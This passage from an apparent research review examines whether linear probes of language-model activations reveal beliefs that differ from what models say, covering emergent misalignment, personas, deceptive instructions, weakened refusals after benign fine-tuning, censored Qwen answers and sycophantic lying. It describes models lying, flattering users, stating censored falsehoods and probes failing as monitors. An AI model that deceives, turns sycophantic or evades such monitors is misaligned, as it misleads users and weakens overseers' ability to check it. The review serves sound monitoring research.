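The lifts under emergent misalignment persist, and even grow, when scored with the frozen probe. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as evidence that the claims moved along the original truth direction. However, they report the frozen scores only for these two categories, and a frozen probe with its old calibration would also show a larger lift if fine-tuning raised all of the model's scores. In their most heavily trained misaligned models, part of the lift was a shift that raised the neutral claims too.

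For character training, the rise of era-believed claims shrinks to 0.04. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the frozen direction but recalibrated it on the trained model's own true and false statements, the rise was 0.39. The estimate for the same models is therefore 0.04, 0.20 or 0.39, depending on the probe and its calibration. All three are positive, so era-believed claims probably moved toward the true region, but it's unclear by how much.

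Character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, but a model can do this to stay in character without representing those truths as false. The frozen probe doesn't confirm that character training lowers the model's belief in truths that the persona's era rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s.

The frozen probe also shows how a role can produce an apparent shift in belief. Compared with the original model, persona training raised the uncalibrated layer-56 scores of era-believed claims by 0.93 relative to era-false ones, mostly because the era-false scores fell while the era-believed scores barely moved. Character training produced a smaller relative shift of 0.56.

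### How well the probe predicts behaviour

If the probe and the challenge test both measure belief, a model should more often defend claims that the probe scores higher. Sturgeon and colleagues checked this on 1,800 era-believed statements in the persona-trained models. The correlation between probe score and defending a claim was positive for 14 of the 15 personas, but the within-persona average was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

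Some claims may score higher and be easier to defend because they are more plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore repeated the test using the change in each claim's score during training, and the correlation fell to 0.15. They used scores from layer 30, where the plain-text probe is unreliable on chat-formatted statements, so the true relationship may differ. Within the emergent misalignment categories, they found almost no correlation (−0.05).

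Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a model's behavior and its probe scores are each misleading on their own. A persona-trained model fluently asserts claims that people believed in the persona's era, but the probe still scores them well below true claims, and the model gives them up when challenged. The misaligned model defends obvious errors that the probe still scores as false. Sturgeon and colleagues also conclude that the two kinds of evidence are more informative together, which the results for the persona models support better than those for the misaligned models.

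### Might the probe read plausibility?

The worry that truth probes track likelihood or coherence matters here because era-believed claims are plausible-sounding falsehoods that many old books assert.

Sturgeon and colleagues respond by training a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false claims. It reached 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. They infer that the model represents what a persona would endorse separately from what is true. This answers the objection that the truth probe merely predicts what the persona would say, but the truth probe could still be tracking plausibility in general, since era-false claims can sound plausible too. A near-zero cosine is also weak evidence, as it was when Zolfaghari compared the fingerprint with the honesty direction. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the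 character-trained Llama, where removing the endorsement direction from the activations left 61% of the rise in era-believed claims.

The truth probe's average scores are better evidence that it doesn't mainly track how often people have asserted a claim. They were −1.10 for era-believed claims (superseded theories), −0.97 for era-false claims (invented ones) and 0.41 for true claims that the era accepted. If the probe mainly tracked frequency of assertion, the superseded theories should have scored higher than the invented ones, but they scored slightly lower. Plausibility may still affect the scores after fine-tuning, when the model has learned to produce text in which those theories are likely.

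### A new worldview or another role?

The worldview explanation of emergent misalignment conflicts with the results on single false facts, where models became most misaligned when they still represented the truth, but the two studies probed different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact contradicted by the training, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims about history that the training never mentioned. A model could keep its medical knowledge and still change what it represents about Stalin.

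Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also measured eight character traits in the activations of models trained on wrong answers. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased most, and they increased more when the answers were more wrong. This fits the earlier suggestion that such models learn the role of a dishonest speaker. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives some indirect support for a shared mechanism, because three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in every fine-tuned model. But a dishonest speaker would still know that the Holocaust happened, so this role doesn't explain why the probe scores denial as closer to true.

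One of Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments complicates the worldview explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, which made only 1.3% of its answers misaligned. The lift for denial of atrocities was still 0.23, but claims that AI systems should dominate humans moved 0.36 away from the true region, and claims endorsing betrayal moved 0.31 away. A coherent malevolent worldview should have moved these claims toward the true region too. Many of the claims are also value judgements, and a probe fitted on facts about cities may respond to something other than truth when it scores praise for a dictator.

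*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned as training continued, and that no internal measure reliably predicted the switches. The paper suggests that emergent misalignment may partly reflect artefacts of the datasets and evaluations. If so, "worldview" is too strong a word for what the probe detects.

### When the prompt tells a model to lie

Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt changes what a model says far more than what it represents as true. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite. Models labelled statements "True" or "False" under an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction. The deceptive instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10% and sharply changed the model's internal features around layers 10 to 16. The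 honest and neutral instructions produced nearly identical features. Some features were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction.

Long and colleagues' results don't show that the model came to represent true statements as false. They averaged each feature over true and false statements together, so a feature that flipped may have responded to the instruction. They also fitted a separate probe for each instruction to predict the word the model was supposed to output. When the model is told to lie, that word is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing the answer. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers select the opposite word.

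The two studies also read activations at different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of the statement, before the model has a question to answer. Long and colleagues read them at the last token before the answer, where they must also encode the word the model is about to choose.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe at that second position can mislead. A model has to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be reading either one. With rivals, they are opposites, so

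AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A Gemma-2-9B model was given the true value of a bit in its prompt and instructed to deceive rivals. A probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.015 for the true value on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial, at the same token, reached 1.000. The model's activations therefore still encoded the truth, although the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a retained copy of the bit from the prompt.

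Refitting a probe can also create an apparent flip. Jayabahu tried different wordings of the deceptive instruction on Llama-3.1-8B. For one wording, a probe refitted on ally trials scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on another wording and left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same activations. Both probes had scored perfectly on ally trials.

The truth direction depends on the model's task as well as on the token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, adding the question made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. Results were similar when both prompts ended with a full stop, so the change came from asking for a judgement and not from the final character.

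Role-play can also reverse a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B and read its activations at the "Yes" or "No" of an answer. They had trained their probe partly on a prompt that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probe wouldn't simply track the expected reply. After a role-play about the spiritual power of chakras, the probe still scored false answers on that topic as more factual than true ones, while its readings for general science questions hardly changed. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to the role the model is playing, not to a change in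 its knowledge.

Given these results, a plausible explanation for why role-play looks shallow in one study and deep in another is that the studies read activations at different positions. Who is speaking can't alone explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn. But the last token of a statement still differs from a "Yes" that answers a question. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the Darwin model whether the aether carries light and reading activations at both the end of the claim and the answer, with probes fitted on examples in and out of character. If only the reading at the answer changes, the role affects how the model answers more than what it represents about the aether.

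## Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

The role-play studies read activations at different positions, but they also use different models and probes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of position. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) read the same models at two positions, although their probes detect harmful requests instead of true statements.

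Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on ordinary data can weaken those refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests Cao and colleagues gave it. After LoRA fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the random seed. After the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead, it complied with 0.3%.

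The Alpaca-trained model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. The refusal rate would look the same in both cases, but developers would have to restore the distinction in the first case and its link to refusal in the second.

### The end of the request and the end of the template

After the user's request, a chat model's template, a fixed wrapper around each message, adds a few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations depend on the request. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these tokens.

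Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the request's last token clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it. At the template's last token, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They therefore describe the harmfulness readout as the model's belief. This readout barely changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

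### 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness readout also survives harmless fine-tuning. They used eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion weights and five datasets. Three of the datasets contain general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one contains mathematics problems (GSM8K), and one contains medical exam questions (MedQA). They trained each model on each dataset with LoRA, using three random seeds, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They produced another 18 by full fine-tuning, updating all the weights of two models on the three instruction datasets.

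Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes for each original model, at every layer and both positions, on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and tested them on 288 other requests of each kind. A language model judged whether each answer to a harmful request complied, and a second judge agreed with it on 98% of the answers. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, as it did in 84 of the 138 models.

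### Measuring how much separation remains

AUROC isn't sensitive enough for this comparison, because it can stay near 1 even when the two classes have moved much closer together. Cao and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the classes relative to their spread,

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / pooled standard deviation,

and defined

retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before fine-tuning.

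A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the classes as well as it did before fine-tuning. In this invented example, fine-tuning lowers the scores of harmful requests and leaves the average score of harmless ones unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful score | 4 | 0.4 |
| Average harmless score | −4 | −4 |
| Standard deviation in each class | 1 | 1.3 |
| d′ | 8 | 3.4 |

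Retention is 3.4/8, or about 0.42. If the scores follow bell curves, AUROC is still about 0.99, but a cut-off at 0 now misses about 38% of harmful requests, up from almost none.

### Opposite verdicts on the same models

The real models behaved much like the example at the template's last token, but not at the request's.

| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Median retention, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
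| Median retention, refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUROC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, refusal weakened | at most 3% | median 39% |
| Correlation of retention with the rise in compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

One version of Ministral-8B, trained on programming instructions, complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3%. The separation between harmful and harmless requests was 1.03 times its original value when probed at the end of the request, but 0.45 times when probed at the end of the template. An auditor who used only one of these probes would therefore conclude either that fine-tuning had left the model's distinction intact or that it had eroded it, depending on the probe's position.

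In models with weakened refusals, fine-tuning moved the activations at the request by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activation, but it preserved the separation between harmful and harmless activations along the probe's direction.

At the template's last token, models that lost more separation refused less (correlation −0.87 across all 138 models, and −0.69 to −0.93 within single models). Mathematics training usually left refusals intact, but in OLMo-2-13B it raised compliance by 23 to 35 points, and those versions retained the least separation of any LoRA models (0.20 to 0.23). In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

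The same pattern appeared among individual requests. A score of 0 matches the original model's average harmless request, and a score of 1 matches its average harmful one. At the template's last token, the harmful requests that a weakened model accepted had a median score of 0.39, while those it refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the accepted requests still scored 0.95.

A reading at the template could therefore warn a developer about weakened refusals before the model writes any answers. It can rank versions of one model, but its values can't be compared between models. Some Gemma versions retained only 0.42 to 0.50 even though their compliance rose by at most 8 points, while Qwen3-32B versions with weakened refusals retained 0.57 to 0.76.

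### How much of the loss concerns harm?

Fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers, so it might disturb every readout at the token where answers begin. To check this, Cao and colleagues froze a probe for a property unrelated to harm, whether a request was longer than the median for its class.

| Median retention at the template's last token | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness probe | 0.38 | 0.87 |
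| Request-length probe | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The length probe lost separation too, so part of the harmfulness probe's loss probably comes from a general change at this token. But the gap between the two groups of models was 0.49 for harmfulness and only 0.14 for length. The harmfulness probe also ranked every version with weakened refusals below every version of the same model that still refused as before. The length probe did this in only two of the eight models.

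Request length doesn't explain the harmfulness probe's readings either. The contrast between the two positions was almost unchanged on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts.

Refitting the probe on each fine-tuned model raised median retention at the template from 0.38 to 0.67 where refusal had weakened. About half of the loss therefore came from a change in how the model arranges the information. The rest was a loss of separation that a new linear probe couldn't recover. Duan found almost complete recovery after retraining probes, but measured it in AUROC, which can miss this kind of loss.

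The token position of the probe may also help explain why Duan found that frozen probes often deteriorate while Tsatsos found that they transfer well. Duan read the final token of the chat-formatted prompt. Tsatsos used prompts without a chat template and averaged the activations over their last eight tokens, which is closer to Cao and colleagues' position at the end of the request. The two studies also used different models, data and kinds of training, any of which could explain the different results.

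### A threshold that fails without false alarms

The probe at the template's last token still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, so a new threshold could catch most of the harmful requests it missed. In the invented example, moving the threshold from 0 to −1.8, halfway between the new averages, reduces the misses from 38% to about 5%, with about 5% false alarms.

The difficulty is noticing that the threshold needs to move. Shire and Kim mostly found the opposite failure, a rise in false alarms, and could restore the intended rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without new labels. That method would do little here, because the harmless requests kept their scores and none crossed the old threshold in any of Cao and colleagues' models. A developer who checked only harmless prompts would see nothing wrong while the probe missed more harmful ones. To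 detect this failure, the developer would need to rescore some known harmful requests after each update.

### Recognising harm or recognising wording

The near-perfect scores at the request's last token partly reflect an easy test, because Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which may differ in style. On requests from other sources, the original models' probes separated harmful from ordinary requests with an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.96. In versions with weakened refusals, median retention on these requests was 0.84 at the request and 0.46 at the template. Retention was still higher at the request, but calling the request readout "intact" overstates how well it works on unfamiliar data.

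The old threshold transferred poorly to these sources even before fine-tuning.

| Flagged in the original models | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar harmful requests | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 1–6% | 47–83% |

The template probe detects a much larger share of harmful requests, but it also flags many harmless ones of a kind that models tend to refuse. This is consistent with the probe detecting an inclination to refuse.

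*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that the request probe reads more than wording. Across 15 models, it examines prompts that one model refused and another answered. The readouts at the request's last token were only weakly related to which model refused, while those at the template's last token followed each model's own decision much more closely. This supports distinguishing the two positions.

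However, the request readout was much weaker on reworded prompts. The harm detector that Zhao and colleagues built from it fell from near-perfect to a median AUROC of 0.62, below the 0.75 of a classifier that only counted words. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class reached 0.809, but a classifier trained on the same examples using general-purpose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) nearly matched it at 0.794. The probe was clearly better on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

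A probe can therefore keep working after fine-tuning simply because the model still represents the request's topic and wording, as any competent language model must. That would be enough to explain the high retention at the request's last token, but most people mean more than this by recognising harm.

### Is the surviving information used?

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The fall in separation at the template may cause the weaker refusals or just accompany them, and the model may not use the information the probe reads at the request.

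In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied activations from the original model into the same model after harmless fine-tuning, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, the gap between the model's highest score for a refusing token and its highest score for a complying one. But the model calculates those scores directly from that activation, so copying it was almost bound to restore them. The result therefore doesn't show that the change began in the final layer. In Cao and colleagues' models, the two groups had already diverged between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

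Refusals return easily, which is more informative. After fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring its compliance with harmful requests back to zero. Without any retraining, starting the answer with a refusal phrase reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The phrase does not indicate which requests are harmful. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing. But the phrase might make a model refuse any request, so the stronger test is whether the model still answers harmless requests when its answer starts that way.

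To test directly whether information about harmfulness still affects refusal, researchers could change the activations at the request's last token in both the original and the fine-tuned model. If the same push toward "harmful" made the original model refuse but not the fine-tuned one, the information would have survived fine-tuning but would have less influence on refusal. Cao and colleagues' results also cover only supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 32 billion weights, and reinforcement learning might change either readout differently.

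### Why this is not yet a mismatch of belief

A request is neither true nor false, unlike the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun. The closest claim a model could believe is "this request is harmful", and a probe that sorts requests into two groups doesn't show that the model believes that claim. Complying with the request doesn't deny the claim either, since a person can help with a request they know is harmful without saying anything false.

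A test of belief would need the model to make a claim, for example by answering Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm. Cao and colleagues did not ask their fine-tuned models that question. If a model complied with a request that the probe scored as harmful, but said the request could cause harm, its answer would match the probe even though its behavior did not. An answer that the request was harmless would be much closer to a mismatch between what the model believes and what it says.

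## Released chat models that say less than their activations show

A chat model that gives a censored account of the Tiananmen Square protests often states something false, unlike a model that only complies with a harmful request. Developers did not train these chat models for research on model beliefs. They took a base model, which only continues text, and post-trained it, first on example conversations (instruction tuning) and then to give answers that people prefer. Post-training is large-scale fine-tuning, so it could change a model's truth direction or weaken the link between that direction and the model's answers.

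### Truth directions before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They gave each model four labelled examples and a new statement to judge "TRUE" or "FALSE", and computed a truth direction from the activations at the prompt's last token. They fitted probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. Averaging their six results for Llama-3.1-8B gives:

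| Probe fitted on | Applied to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 89.5% |
| Base model | Chat model | 93.2% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 92.7% |

The frozen base probe worked at least as well on the chat model as on the base model, although two-thirds of its gain came from statements about cities. The base model's truth direction could also change the chat model's answers. Du and colleagues added or subtracted it and measured how far the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved towards the opposite extreme. It moved 66% to 90% of the way, depending on the set, compared with 62% to 88% for the chat model's own direction. By contrast, adding the base model's refusal direction made the chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of them.

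Du and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves the internal representation of truth. But they read the activations where the model is about to answer, so some of what post-training preserved may be the final step of turning a verdict into the word "TRUE" or "FALSE".

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a change that Du and colleagues could not have detected with simple facts. They studied sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its answer to agree with the user. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. The control cases had the same question and user biography, but the user named a different answer and the model kept its own.

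Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### How both results can hold

The direction for factual truth can stay where it is while the direction for sycophantic lying turns away from it. A rough calculation shows how small a turn would be enough. Assume that activations vary equally in all directions and that scores follow bell curves. If a probe trained on sycophantic lying reaches an AUROC of 0.95, honest and sycophantic answers are d′ = 2.33 standard deviations apart. A factual probe at an angle θ to that direction registers only

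d′ × cos θ.

An AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a separation of 0.91, and so to an angle of 67°. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a separation of 0.43, and so to an angle of 79°. A 12° rotation would therefore explain the whole drop in the 70B model, and the factual probe would still work on facts.

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine between two probes by how much the test activations vary in each direction. This amounts to correlating the two probes' scores on those activations. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is another reason why the near-zero ordinary cosines in the studies of wrong-answer training and personas are weak evidence.

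The chat models still encoded sycophantic lying. A single probe trained on every kind of falsehood detected each kind about as well as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that models' truth directions range from general ones, which work for almost every kind of statement, to specialised ones, which work for only one. Steering Llama-8B along the most general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering it along most of the specialised directions increased that preference. The general direction may therefore be useful for monitoring even if the model makes little use of it.

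A less troubling explanation for the poor transfer is that a model that switches its answer after hearing from someone with a PhD in mathematics may have changed its mind. Its new answer would not be a lie, and a probe that reads belief should not flag it. If post-training made models easier to persuade, the factual probes' scores would fall even if the models represented lying the same way as before. Researchers could test this by removing the user's message and checking whether the model returns to its first answer.

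### Statements on which a model has no view

The usual truth probe has to classify every statement as true or false, even if the model knows nothing about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third class, "neither". It defines a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge makes the statement probable enough, false if that knowledge makes its negation probable enough, and neither if it does not sufficiently support either one.

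They tested this on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using real statements and invented ones such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even with an added step that let them abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three probes, each separating one class from the other two, and converted their scores z into probabilities,

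p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)).

This method reads every token of a statement instead of only the last, and it transferred better to new subjects than the two-way probes did.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and they take this as evidence that truth and falsehood do not lie on a single axis. This result partly follows from adding a third class. If the "neither" statements lie off the line between the true and false ones, the direction that separates true statements from everything else can't be the exact opposite of the direction that separates false statements from everything else. The "neither" probe may also detect strange names instead of missing knowledge, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need checking against natural examples.

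Still, the third class matters for interpreting any apparent mismatch. If a two-way probe scores a chat model's statement as false, the model may be guessing about a subject on which it has no belief.

An early version of the paper also reported that linear probes work better on chat models than on base models. The abstract of the version accepted for publication in 2026 omits this finding. Du and colleagues' averages show the same pattern, but neither result shows whether post-training made beliefs easier to read or only more accurate.

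### False answers on censored topics

Qwen3 models often refuse to discuss topics such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, or make false claims about them. They sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they have the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used these models to study dishonesty that no researcher had trained into them. They generated 960 questions on 12 topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 for testing. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model.

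Three methods worked best at getting the models to tell the truth:

- **Continuing a document.** Without the usual chat template, the model continued a text in which a "Chinese AI" had given a censored answer and an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply.
- **Examples in the prompt.** The prompt began with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Honesty fine-tuning.** The model trained on honest answers and confessions about unrelated subjects.

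The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts over ten responses per question before honesty fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model itself. The first two methods also worked on much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every falsehood.

Some of these methods may work by disrupting censorship, not by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat exchanges also made answers more honest, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca, the dataset that weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' models. Fine-tuning on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the models less honest.

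### Asking the model or probing it

Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect the models' false answers. The simplest method was to show a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model directly whether its last response contained inaccuracies was less reliable, and the smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

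Linear probes were about as accurate as self-classification on the smaller model and less accurate on the larger one. But they use less compute, because the model does not have to write an assessment.

Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. However, they trained the probes on pairs in which the model gave the same sentence after an instruction to be accurate and after an instruction to be inaccurate. Because the sentence was equally true in both cases, the probes may detect that a model is in a situation that calls for falsehoods. But they chose the instructions and the layer partly by testing on true and false statements, which would favour probes that also track truth.

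The models' outputs are evidence of a real mismatch even without the probes. The models stated falsehoods, classified many of them as false, and stated the facts when quite different methods were used to elicit them. The "Unbiased AI" prompt could be eliciting another role, but honesty fine-tuning does not specify one. An overseer without access to activations could therefore have caught many of these falsehoods by asking the model in a different way, as with the multiple-choice questions for models trained on wrong answers.

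### Forecasters that overstate their confidence

A model can also misreport how sure it is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events from news articles. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%.

The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups forecasts by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

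ECE = Σ (forecasts in group / all forecasts) × |share correct − average confidence|.

For example, if 100 forecasts made with 90% confidence come true 70 times, and 100 made with 50% confidence come true 50 times, ECE is 0.10. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its forecast would be correct. They did this for the forecaster and for two general-purpose models.

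| | Stated ECE | Probe ECE | Stated AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For the forecaster, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones, but its probabilities were better calibrated. The forecaster's stated confidence is miscalibrated, much like the offset in the small model that always answered yes. A table that converts "93%" to "70%" might correct much of the error without access to activations.

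The GLM probes also ranked forecasts better than the models' stated confidence did. But some reasoning texts had already revealed the answer or a probability, and with those cases excluded, the advantage was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air. That makes it the best candidate for a model with confidence that does not reach its output, although its probe was trained on about 12,000 labelled forecasts and its stated confidence had no such training.

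Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of them the written reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107, which is why Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector. But because the stated forecast moved too, comparing the forecasts with and without the article would have revealed the article's influence without a probe.

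### Finding an error without predicting its effect

Even a nearly perfect readout may be a poor guide to what a model will do next. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. In five set-ups using small Qwen and Llama models, a probe detected the inserted error with an AUROC above 0.98. It still reached at least 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training data, so it had not just memorised the kinds it was trained on.

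The same probe could not predict whether the error would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one (AUROC 0.47–0.53). The models' stated confidence was either near zero or near certainty, and low-confidence answers were wrong about as often as high-confidence ones.

When Goel and colleagues had a model redo the corrupted step, the share of cases the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly. They conclude that the probe does not necessarily detect the cause of the wrong answers.

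Activations may still contain information about failure. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to find inserted errors, and one trained to predict failure might do better. The standard models also solved only 23% to 31% of the problems when no error was inserted, so there were few correct answers that an error could have made wrong. Even so, an overseer alerted whenever this probe fired would learn that the context contained a mistake, but not whether the final answer was at risk.

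### Training a model to state the probe's confidence

If a probe's confidence estimate is better than the one a model states, developers could train the model to state the probe's estimate. Rescaling the model's own number may not always be enough. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single linear feature governs how uncertain a model sounds, and that it is only moderately correlated with the model's actual uncertainty about its answer's meaning.

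Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted a probe to Qwen3-14B's activations at the last token before its final answer, after it had finished reasoning. They used the probe to score the model's answers to trivia questions, and replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score. In one case the model had named York, instead of Glasgow, as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85, which they replaced with 66. They left the rest of each answer unchanged, dropped examples whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the remaining examples.

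| Stated confidence on three datasets outside the training data | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned with the original numbers | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on how often the model answered each question correctly | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's numbers | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The third row shows that training on how often the model was right produced a worse-calibrated model than training on the probe's score, even though the first label is more accurate. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's ranking from its own hidden state, but has to memorise any variation in the labels that this state does not encode.

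The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Among several answers to the same question, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.65. It also misses confident misconceptions, since its average confidence was still 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in every order of the options. A model trained on such a probe will therefore, like an honest person, report its mistaken beliefs confidently.

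### Whether the internal signal survives

Xi and colleagues' main comparisons are between the trained model's stated confidence and a probe on the original model, not the trained one. These comparisons show that the signal reached the output, but not whether it remained as readable in the activations. At least the training did not directly reward the model for fooling the probe, because the researchers had fixed the probe's scores in advance.

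*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar method. Before fine-tuning, probes on seven of eight models distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88, while the models' average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the stated confidence towards the internal estimate while the model writes, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. It involves no fine-tuning, so the question of whether the internal estimate survives fine-tuning does not arise.

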